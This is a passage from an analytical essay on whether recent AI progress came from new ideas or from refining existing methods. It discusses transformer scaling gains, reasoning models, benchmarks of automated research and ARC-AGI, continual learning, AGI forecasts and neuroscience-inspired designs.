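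$$C^{\,1 - \alpha_{\text{old}}/\alpha_{\text{new}}}$$

With the measured exponents, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as compute to the power 0.28, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. The advantage was already growing in the experiments, where the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

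Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the compute of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the switch to the transformer gives a gain of 352 times, the 2022 correction to the ratio of model size to text gives 3.7 times, and everything else gives 2.6 times. The combined gain is about 3,360 times, so Ho's 22,000 is only 6.5 times higher. Because the gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms, which gives the transformer 72 percent and the 2022 correction about 16 percent.

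The transformer, introduced in 2017, accounts for most of what looked like a decade of steady progress. Each year's best models seem to gain about 63 percent a year in efficiency when compared with an LSTM, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at about two times. The steady yearly gain came largely from the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which grew as labs used more compute.

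This is good evidence for the view, held by Sutskever and others, that the field needs new ideas, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that further progress may depend on new architectures. But at the scale of their ablations, the transformer gave only about a sixfold gain. Labs raised that gain to hundreds of times by spending more on compute, as proponents of the incremental view recommend.

New ideas are also harder to recognise because their advantage can grow with scale. The next transformer might look modest in a small laboratory, or even worse than the current one, and show its advantage only in a run that the laboratory can't afford. That weakens Sutskever's point that the original breakthroughs needed few chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues more hopefully that if nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would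 by now beat an LSTM so clearly that someone would notice. On that account, good ideas eventually become visible to everyone as compute gets cheaper.

### How far the study can be trusted

The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. The biggest runs used less than 10¹⁸ operations, so the 2023 estimate extrapolates to runs more than ten thousand times larger. It is also sensitive to small errors in the exponents. If the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's were 25 percent narrower or wider, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times. The two big changes account for most of the gain throughout that range, so the ranking is more reliable than the numbers. Researchers have also spent years learning to tune transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so the LSTM may have done worse than it could have.

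Ho's figure of 22,000 is uncertain too. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho says the original estimate assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this may have inflated the yearly rate by as much as nine times, and Ho calls the objection potentially devastating. The gain that Gundlach and colleagues try to explain may therefore be smaller than they thought.

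Their largest omission is training data. They measured loss on one fixed collection of web text, so they couldn't detect gains from better text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired each year's best-known public model recipe from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public text collection and scored the models on simple question-answering tests. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest text improved scores as much as using 12 times the compute, and the newest recipe as much as using 3.7 times. All the recipes were transformers, so this is compatible with the finding that refinements to the transformer help little.

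Sorting web pages by quality is a very incremental kind of AI research, so the result supports the incremental view. However, Patel and Han point out that the models were small and could learn only some of the available data, while a very large model may do best when trained on nearly all of it. The supply of human writing to clean is also finite. They add that much of the progress of the past two years has come from reinforcement learning, which neither experiment covers.

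### Were reasoning models a new idea?

Many people consider reasoning models the most important change since the transformer. These models write out a long chain of working before they answer. They learn to do so through reinforcement learning, with an automatic check that marks the final answer right or wrong. Forethought thinks this change has probably produced the greatest single leap in AI performance of recent years. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that it improves performance about as much as using ten times the pretraining compute would, though reasoning models cost more to run.

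There is a good case for calling reasoning models a refinement. The network is still a transformer, reinforcement learning is decades old, and labs were already using it with human raters. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, argues in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that no further breakthroughs are necessary. His position is much easier to hold if reasoning models count among the methods already in use.

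There is an equally good case for calling reasoning models a new idea. The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 concerned pretraining, and no one could have predicted reasoning models from them. Silver and Sutton can also cite these models as partial support for their view that systems must learn from the results of their own attempts as well as by imitating people.

Progress counts as incremental only if it stays within a training method already in use. Whether reasoning models qualify depends on whether "training method" means reinforcement learning in general or its specific use on long written reasoning. Neither this definition nor other tests settle the question.

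| Change | Architecture | Training method | Does the gain grow with compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | new | much as before | yes |
| More text for each weight (2022) | same | same, in different proportions | yes |
| Newer normalisation and position encoding | small changes | same | no, in small experiments |
| Mixture of experts | modified | much as before | probably |
| Reasoning models (2024) | same | new use of an old method | unknown |

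The last column doesn't reliably separate ideas from refinements. The 2022 correction changed only a ratio, yet its benefit grows with compute at the largest scales. Mixture of experts is also hard to classify. Gundlach and colleagues treated its gain as a fixed factor of two, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain increases with scale. One estimates it at 7 times for runs of 10²² operations, and the other at 20 times for runs of 10²⁰.

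Nobody has published a clean measurement of how much reasoning models gain from reward-based training. Forethought suspects that the gain grows with scale, because a model that almost never solves a problem earns almost no rewards to learn from. If so, a lab that tried this training on a small model might have given it up.

For someone deciding what to fund, it is more useful to ask whether a lab had to pay for work that might have failed than whether its ideas were new. OpenAI took that risk with reasoning models, so by this test they were exploratory research, even though every component was familiar.

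### Can current systems find the missing ideas?

If AI systems could do exploratory research themselves, it would matter less whether companies neglect it. Brockman and some critics of the labs are counting on this. Tworek thinks deep learning research "is done", according to The Decoder, and Core Automation plans to automate its own research first.

In autumn 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set targets of a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 (The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*). In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had met the September target. By "intern" it means a system that people can give a clearly specified piece of research, even one that would take an experienced researcher several days. OpenAI still expects the automated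 researcher by March 2028, but now describes it as working under human supervision, which seems a less ambitious goal than full autonomy.

By mid-August, AI agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by OpenAI's research staff. But a day of agent time isn't worth a day of a researcher's time, and OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such figures. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, such as choosing what to work on, and people still set the priorities.

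In November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first of its released models to reach that threshold, according to the safety report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

#### Designing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the best measurement of how well models do the parts of research other than writing code. It contains eight open-ended AI research problems. A sample problem is to choose 500 million tokens from five billion tokens of messy web text in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them predicts clean text as well as possible. This sample was published but not used in the test. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate, fixed AI model writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one graphics processor.

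Twenty-four human experts, many from leading labs, worked under the same limits with the same coding model, and at least two tried each problem. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt on each problem. If the expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a given score and the model needs 10, the model is twice as efficient.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

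Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model check 540 of the submissions for novelty. Most followed a known recipe or combined known parts. Neither the submissions nor about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs contained a component that was missing from the published literature. The human experts didn't invent anything either, so this may not show that AI is unable to invent a successor to the transformer. Forty hours on one processor may have been too little time and computing power for invention, or the problems may not have required it. In mathematics, where experts could check the argument, an OpenAI model did find something new when it disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances.

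The problems also came with a clear score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four of them, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts. With only four problems, the drop could be chance, and the experts had a score to work with. But the result is relevant to the search for missing ideas, because nobody has a scoring program for continual learning in general, let alone for AGI.

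#### Choosing what to work on

Researchers have to choose a problem before they can design an experiment. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested the skill of choosing problems, using AI-written proposals for AI safety research. Experienced safety researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals about which the researchers felt strongly and whose scores were at least two points apart out of five.

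The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' favourite 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. Almost all the models scored statistically close to guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

With 92 pairs, each score could be off by about ten points, so the scores don't reliably rank the models. Fable 5 got 69 percent right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. That would leave only about 4 correct out of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that in such pairs the models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question.

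The test's correct answers are also only what other researchers preferred, and researchers can be wrong about which ideas will work, as the long neglect of neural networks shows. One reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the models had no web search and little time to think.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing models' proposals with the work that researchers went on to publish. A proposal that doesn't match could still be good, since the field might have missed it, so experts also judged proposals and papers without knowing which came from AI. Among those that didn't match the field's choices, they rated the AI proposals as less feasible and less likely to succeed than the human papers.

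When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how AI speeds up its own development, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, partly because it assumes that the ability to choose good problems improves as fast as the ability to design experiments. *TASTE* shows that the best model still trailed the researchers in August, but it doesn't show how fast models are improving, so it can't confirm that assumption.

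## Which abilities are missing and whether current methods supply them

Labs need another new idea only if their systems lack some ability that refining current methods can't supply. Researchers who think such abilities are missing tend to name the same six.

| Ability | Meaning | Who calls it missing | A test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | learning after release without losing earlier skills | Hassabis, Tworek | After a month in a job, does the system do it better, with its other skills intact? |
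| Long-term memory | keeping facts and events from one session to the next | Hassabis | Does it remember what the user showed it last weekend? |
| Data efficiency | learning from little experience | Chollet, Flapping Airplanes | Can it work out a new puzzle's rule from a few examples? |
| Long-horizon planning | pursuing a goal over days or weeks | Hassabis, Astera | Can it deliver a project that a paying client would accept? |
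| World models | predicting what an action will change | LeCun, Silver and Sutton | Can it win an unfamiliar game without instructions? |
| Consistency | doing equally well however someone puts the question | Hassabis, Sutskever | Does it get every version of an easy question right? |

Hassabis named three of the six missing abilities at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He said current systems could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still made mistakes in elementary maths when questions were posed in a certain way. He also said they could plan over short periods but not long ones, Sharma reports in *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*. Ten months later, some of these gaps have narrowed much more than others.

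### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to measure all such gaps at once. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's, and they leave out physical skills. Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built over more than a century by giving people many kinds of tests and finding which scores rise and fall together.

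Hendrycks and colleagues adapted tests of this kind for AI systems and grouped them under ten abilities, each worth ten points. A system that scores all hundred points counts as an AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
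| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Most of the 30-point gain came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. The score for storing memories did not change. GPT-5 scored zero on memory tests that resemble everyday office work, such as recalling the name of someone the user met yesterday, explaining the main conflict in last weekend's film, and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week.

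The total depends heavily on the weights. If storing memories counted for 30 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70, GPT-5's total would fall from 57 to 44. If it counted for nothing, the total would be 63. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that although the theory may be independent of AI, the choice of tests and weights is not. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable, and they recommend publishing a system's scores on all ten abilities. They write that a system with 90 points and no ability to store memories would suffer from a kind of amnesia.

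*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also points out that the definition doesn't state whether a system passes if it does each task only when asked. A model that answers every question well but never notices that a task needs doing could score 100, though few employers would think it matched a well-educated adult.

In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year, mainly because continual learning, hallucinations and visual understanding were unsolved problems. They also warned about "capability contortions", in which one strength hides a weakness. For example, a model with no lasting memory can appear to remember by rereading everything each time, but this fails when there is too much to reread.

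### Why networks forget

Training a model on something new can destroy what it already knows, so engineers don't simply let it keep learning after release. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, can occur even in a network with only two weights.

Suppose a network multiplies its first input by w₁ and its second by w₂, and adds the results. It first has to learn that the inputs (1, 1) should give 2, and training settles on w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, which is correct. Next it has to learn that (1, 0) should give 0. Because the second input is zero, only w₁ affects the answer, so training lowers w₁ from 1 to 0. The network now gets (1, 0) right, but it answers 1 instead of 2 for (1, 1).

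The weights w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2 would have given both answers correctly. Training didn't find them because it reduced only the error on the new fact, which doesn't measure damage to the old one. Training that alternates between the two facts does reach 0 and 2. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the effect in 1989, when a network that had learned sums containing a 1 forgot them while learning sums containing a 2.

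A large language model has billions of weights, and each one contributes to many skills, so adjusting them for one task can make the model worse at others. Pretraining avoids this problem by mixing text on every subject, so that no single topic dominates the adjustments for long. The tasks in a job aren't mixed this way. A model that spent a week adjusting its weights only to one company's invoices would get better at invoices and might get worse at French.

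The most dependable workaround is periodic retraining, in which a lab trains on a mixture of old and new material and releases a new version. This prevents forgetting for the same reason as alternating between the two facts, but it is slow and expensive, and the new version learns nothing specific to one user's job.

Another workaround is a long context, where the model gets everything relevant as input each time. Someone who reads and hears 20,000 words a day takes in about 27,000 tokens, which would fill a million-token context in just over five weeks. Longer contexts also take more computation, because a transformer computes each new token from all the earlier ones. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that long contexts fail for work that builds on days or weeks of experience.

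External memory avoids the limit by having the model write notes or search a store of past records, so that only the relevant part goes into its input. A related method, compaction, replaces old context with a summary. Both lose whatever the model didn't write down or look up. *AMemGym* (2026) tests memory in long simulated conversations between a user and an assistant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, scored 0.33 out of 1 on memory, and four open models scored between 0.15 and 0.26. Those models are now well behind the leaders, so their scores are only a baseline.

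Long contexts and external memory don't change a model's weights. Retraining does, but it happens only occasionally and in the lab. Hassabis thinks models should also learn while people use them. In January, Google released Personal Intelligence, which draws on a user's own data. Hassabis called it "baby steps" and told Kantrowitz that he wanted a method that changes the model itself over time, a problem that "has not been cracked yet".

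Researchers have tried several ways to preserve a model's old skills while it learns new ones. Elastic weight consolidation slows changes to the weights that matter most for old skills. Other methods put new knowledge into separate weights. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest doing this with a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. Removing the adapter restores the original skills. But new lessons share the adapter's weights, so over a long series, later lessons can overwrite earlier ones.

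Google researchers led by Ali Behrouz proposed a more thorough change, Nested Learning, in November 2025. An ordinary language model's weights stay fixed after training, while its context changes with every token. Nested Learning treats a model as several learning processes, one inside another, each with its own pace. The fast parts take in recent information, and the slow parts protect older knowledge. In small tests, the researchers' trial model, Hope, predicted text more accurately than a standard transformer. Google has not released a flagship model that learns this way.

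A limited form of learning after release already works. The breakthrough in the 2024 contest for Chollet's ARC puzzles was test-time training, in which a program adjusts a model's weights on the few examples that come with a puzzle before it answers. The model does learn from new experience, but the programs normally start each puzzle from the original weights, which avoids forgetting but also means that nothing learned on one puzzle carries over to the next.

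Continual learning is the only one of the six abilities for which nobody has shown a strong result in a leading model. How much the lack of it matters depends on how well notes and summaries can substitute for it, and the best evidence on that comes from the third version of ARC.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Chollet's puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, are a useful record of predictions, because their makers have repeatedly stated what they expected AI to find hard.

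In the 2019 version, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle. The 2025 version keeps the format but combines several rules, and people need about five minutes. The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, words, numbers or cultural symbols. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, has a few possible moves, and must discover how the game works and what counts as winning.

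| Version | Released | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 20% (2020 contest winner) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (2025 contest winner) | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, at release) | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra with a special setup, September 2026) |

The first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark lasted about five years, the second about sixteen months and the third less than six months. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), language models that answer without reasoning at length still did poorly on the original puzzles in March 2026, however large they were. This counts against the view that more text and compute would do everything, though the labs had found a remedy in reasoning models by 2024.

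Scores on version 3 need some explanation. For each level, a system gets a score based on its number of moves, a, and the number a capable human tester needed, h:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A cap limits the credit for using fewer moves than the person. A system that takes ten times as many moves as the person gets 1 percent for the level, and one that takes twice as many gets 25 percent. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first level is worth one fifteenth of the total and the fifth is worth a third. A system that finished only the first level of every game, as efficiently as a person, would score 6.7 percent. The leading models all scored 0.5 percent or lower in March, so they were failing at almost everything beyond the introductory levels, and often at those too.

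The Foundation writes that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The human baseline for each level comes only from people who completed that level, so it is a higher standard than the average person would meet.

### From half a percent to the top

In May 2026 the Foundation reviewed 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored under half a percent. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the models often identified what a move did but couldn't combine these observations into an understanding of the game. In a game called cd82, Opus 4.7 had learned to rotate a container by its fourth move and to pour paint by its sixth, but it never inferred that it had to turn the container the right way before pouring. GPT-5.5 misidentified another game,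 about key combinations, as Breakout. These are failures to build a world model in almost exactly LeCun's sense.

Two months later GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of cd82. OpenAI had changed the software that ran the model, without retraining it. The standard test discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every time. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company kept the reasoning between moves and summarised old context instead of cutting it off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 7.8 percent on the official test and 38.3 percent with the two settings. That is nearly a fivefold difference, while OpenAI's title mentions only a tripling, so the two tests probably differed in other ways.

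Chollet accepted general settings of this kind, provided they weren't made for the benchmark and every customer could use them. The Foundation now reports results from both setups.

| When | Model | Standard test | With the provider's own memory settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
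| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In July, the newsletter writer Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that anyone who extended the line on the chart would expect models to saturate the test by the end of the year. That was right with the providers' settings and nearly right with the standard test. The Foundation was less accurate. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) expected version 3 to require new ideas, and in the spring its paper described machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce major innovations as "still well outside our reach".

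GPT-5.6 Sol's result on version 3 mostly did not require new ideas, since keeping a model's notes is an ordinary improvement. Workarounds for memory can also help a great deal within a single task. Astra at its highest effort went from 62.7 to 98.6 percent when the software preserved its reasoning. But a game that people finish in about twenty minutes or less doesn't test whether a model can remember something from last month.

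The leap between models is harder to classify. Anthropic hasn't explained Opus 5's gain. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* calls it plausible that the company had people label attempts at similar puzzles, then used reinforcement learning to reward exploration and self-correction. Anthropic developed the model after the format of the games became public, which would have made this easy. If so, the gain was a refinement, like OpenAI's fix for its models' trouble with real companies' code.

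Training on similar puzzles would also make the gain less general, and there is some evidence of that. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the same genre, though the Witness results can't establish what data Anthropic used.

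The Foundation had the same worry about its earlier versions. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 referred to colours in its reasoning by the number code that ARC puzzles use, although the instructions never mentioned ARC or the code. A lab can generate millions of similar puzzles, keep the correct solutions and train on them until few new puzzles differ much from those in the training data. The Foundation therefore made the private games in version 3 different from the public ones, which makes Astra's score more convincing than a similar score on version 2.

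### What Astra's result does and doesn't establish

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. The model also turned each game into a compact set of logical rules, using a shorthand it invented to track the state and plan ahead.

This is good evidence that current systems can form world models, at least of small worlds with fixed rules. Nothing in these games changes while the player thinks, and everything visible fits on one screen. LeCun's complaint is about the physical world, where a robot has to predict what a tipped cup will do, and games on a grid of coloured cells can't show whether current systems can do that. The result is awkward for Marcus, who thought that networks needed built-in machinery for variables and rules. Astra wrote its own rules, although OpenAI hasn't disclosed its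 architecture.

Whether current methods are data-efficient depends on what is counted. Astra needed few moves in each game, which is what the test measures. The test doesn't count the computation used to choose those moves. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while a person can finish most of the games in a few minutes. The test also doesn't count pretraining, although Chollet's definition measures efficiency relative to prior knowledge, including what a model gains from pretraining.

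Researchers outside the big labs have made progress on the other kind of efficiency, learning with little prior data. One of the 2025 prizewinners, the Tiny Recursive Model, has seven million weights and solved 45 percent of a test set from ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent of one from ARC-AGI-2. Another, CompressARC, has 76,000 weights, which start at random values and are trained only on the puzzle it is solving. It took about twenty minutes per puzzle on one graphics card and solved 20 percent of an ARC-AGI-1 set. In 2026, a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached about 36 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Critics accuse industry of neglecting new ideas like these. However, these models score far below the large ones, and nobody has shown that they work on anything much broader than puzzles.

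Yi-Chia Chen of the Fields Model Initiative, an Austrian nonprofit project, won the 2026 contest for version 2 with 91.25 percent. Chen's system used open-source AI and had no internet access, according to the project's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). The winning score a year earlier was 24 percent, and Faisal credits the gains to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation. Three other teams also passed 85 percent in 2026, so the necessary techniques are no longer limited to a few rich companies.

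The Foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027, aimed at inventing ideas instead of applying known ones. This is a change from the standard Chollet set in December 2024, when he wrote that AGI will have arrived once people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. Invention isn't easy for ordinary humans. If his team now has to test invention to find something AI can't do, puzzles that meet his old standard must be getting scarce.

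### Hard exams, paid projects and easy questions

Scores on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, rose almost as fast as scores on ARC. When Epoch AI introduced the hardest tier, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The tier covers only mathematics, but fourteen months earlier its problems were a standard example of what AI couldn't do.

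*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closest to testing long-horizon planning. It gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measured how often the agents' work was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

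A rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in thirteen months is very fast, but the agents' work still falls short of the professional's in more than half of the projects. Astra solves nearly every problem in the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark but delivers acceptable work on one freelance project in five. One explanation, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is that reasoning models do well where they have broad knowledge of a field and can learn from an exact check of whether an answer is right. Mathematics provides both. A client's opinion of an animation or a floor plan is much harder to turn into a training signal, though judging by the recent scores, labs seem to be finding ways.

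In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) at Google collected 544 questions that are easy for people, starting from questions that some model had previously got wrong. The five best of eighteen models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86 percent when a model had to answer correctly on every repeated attempt and every close variant of a question.

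The fall from about 97 to 86 percent is what we would expect if every answer had an independent 3 percent chance of being wrong, because the model would then get all five versions of a question right 86 percent of the time. If its mistakes were confined to a few questions that it could never answer, repeating the test would barely change its score. Current models seem to make at least some of their mistakes at random, which is what Hassabis meant when he complained about a gold medallist failing at elementary maths.

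Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that models had often gotten wrong, so it understates how reliable the models are on ordinary questions. It also tests an ability that refinement has steadily improved. Still, 73 percent of the wrong answers came from visual perception, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. Hendrycks and colleagues' measure also placed vision among GPT-5's weak areas. Fixing most of the remaining errors on this exam would therefore require better visual perception, which reasoning models, the major advance of recent years, do little to provide.

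### Does a gain on one test mean a gain in general?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a single underlying quantity, which psychologists call the general factor or g, predicts much of their scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) looks for such a quantity in language models, using five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. Among nineteen models with complete results, a single factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores. On a scale set by the weakest and strongest models, scores on this factor rose from 0 for Llama 2, an open model from July 2023, to 58 for GPT-4 and 100 for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

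If a benchmark gain usually came from training on that benchmark alone, the scores wouldn't rise together so closely. This result therefore supports the incremental view, on which one general model improves at everything. But the five tests all use written questions with definite answers, and newer models have more compute, data and reinforcement learning. Scores that share a cause will correlate whether or not that cause resembles intelligence. Adding tests based on last weekend's film, a freelance project and an unfamiliar game would almost certainly weaken the common factor, because the same model can now score 98 percent on one kind of test and 21 percent on another.

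Opus 5's results on ARC-AGI-3 and Witness show how to make a benchmark gain more informative. A general improvement should carry over to a private test of the same ability that the developer has never seen. If the gain shrinks there, part of it came from preparation. A large gain on a single public test shows that a lab can teach a skill once it can score it, which is how Brockman thinks progress works. For Chollet, only acquiring the skill unaided counts as general intelligence, and such a gain doesn't show that the model could have done so. Under OpenAI's charter, a skill acquired either way would count.

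### How the forecasts moved

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of outside experts and superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), among those assuming it will happen this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. At the time, the leading models still scored around 1 percent or lower on ARC-AGI-3, and nobody outside OpenAI had used Astra.

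The question also required AI to beat excellent professionals in *every* such occupation, so a single job where AI still fell short, perhaps in diplomacy or live theatre, would delay the date by decades. AGI in the sense of matching people across most cognitive tasks could arrive much earlier. It can therefore be reasonable to forecast 2030 for that kind of AGI and 2050 for the panel's milestone.

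The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his timeline after the summer's results. Earlier in the year, he had put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how fast AI had advanced in mathematics. Hassabis had shortened his own timeline the month before.

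AI's progress in mathematics is a good reason to expect it to improve at other work that a computer can check, including much of AI research, where a training run produces a score. It is a weaker reason to expect equally fast progress in every field by 2030. Progress on the Remote Labor Index has also been rapid, but it started from a much lower base, and nobody can check the work automatically. Extrapolating from mathematics to every field assumes that labs will find a way to score other kinds of work or that the skills will transfer without scoring.

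The researcher Ege Erdil remains doubtful. In a debate that Patel published on November 27, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil and Patel had seen the same benchmark results. Still, someone who gives a 20 percent chance to such a drastic change within about two years takes the possibility seriously. Erdil's median is also seven to ten years earlier than the panel's, although full automation also includes physical work.

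## Whether neuroscience supplies ideas that work

The clearest gap in today's leading models is continual learning, which a dog manages when it learns new commands all its life without forgetting the old ones. Astera and others who study the brain expect engineers to learn from it how to close such gaps. Brain research has influenced AI since the 1940s, so past cases can be examined for what neuroscientists found, what engineers built, and whether that outperformed a version without the biological idea.

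### The case for studying the brain

Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, argued that very few of the many possible designs for a general intelligence probably work, so engineers should study the brain, the one working example. They expected neuroscience to provide inspiration, where a finding about the brain suggests a new algorithm, and validation, where the discovery that the brain uses an existing algorithm gives a lab reason to persist with it even when it isn't yet performing well. They were interested in the brain's algorithms, not its chemistry, and wrote that "what works is ultimately all that matters".

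The best historical example for advocates of neuroscience-inspired AI is the convolutional network. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells responded to an edge in one place, and others to the same edge anywhere within a wider area. Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with the same two kinds of unit in 1980. LeCun and others later trained such networks on data, and from 2012 they dominated image recognition. The borrowed structure greatly reduced the number of weights to learn. A 5-by-5 filter that slides across an image has 25 weights, whereas connecting every pixel of a 100-by-100 image to every unit of an equally large layer takes 100 million.

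Some of the other ideas credited to neuroscience come from it only if the field is defined broadly. Hassabis and colleagues count psychology as neuroscience, so they include temporal-difference learning, a core method of reinforcement learning that Sutton and Andrew Barto developed alongside research on how animals learn to expect rewards. The method draws heavily on experiments on animal behaviour, but inventing it did not require studying the brain.

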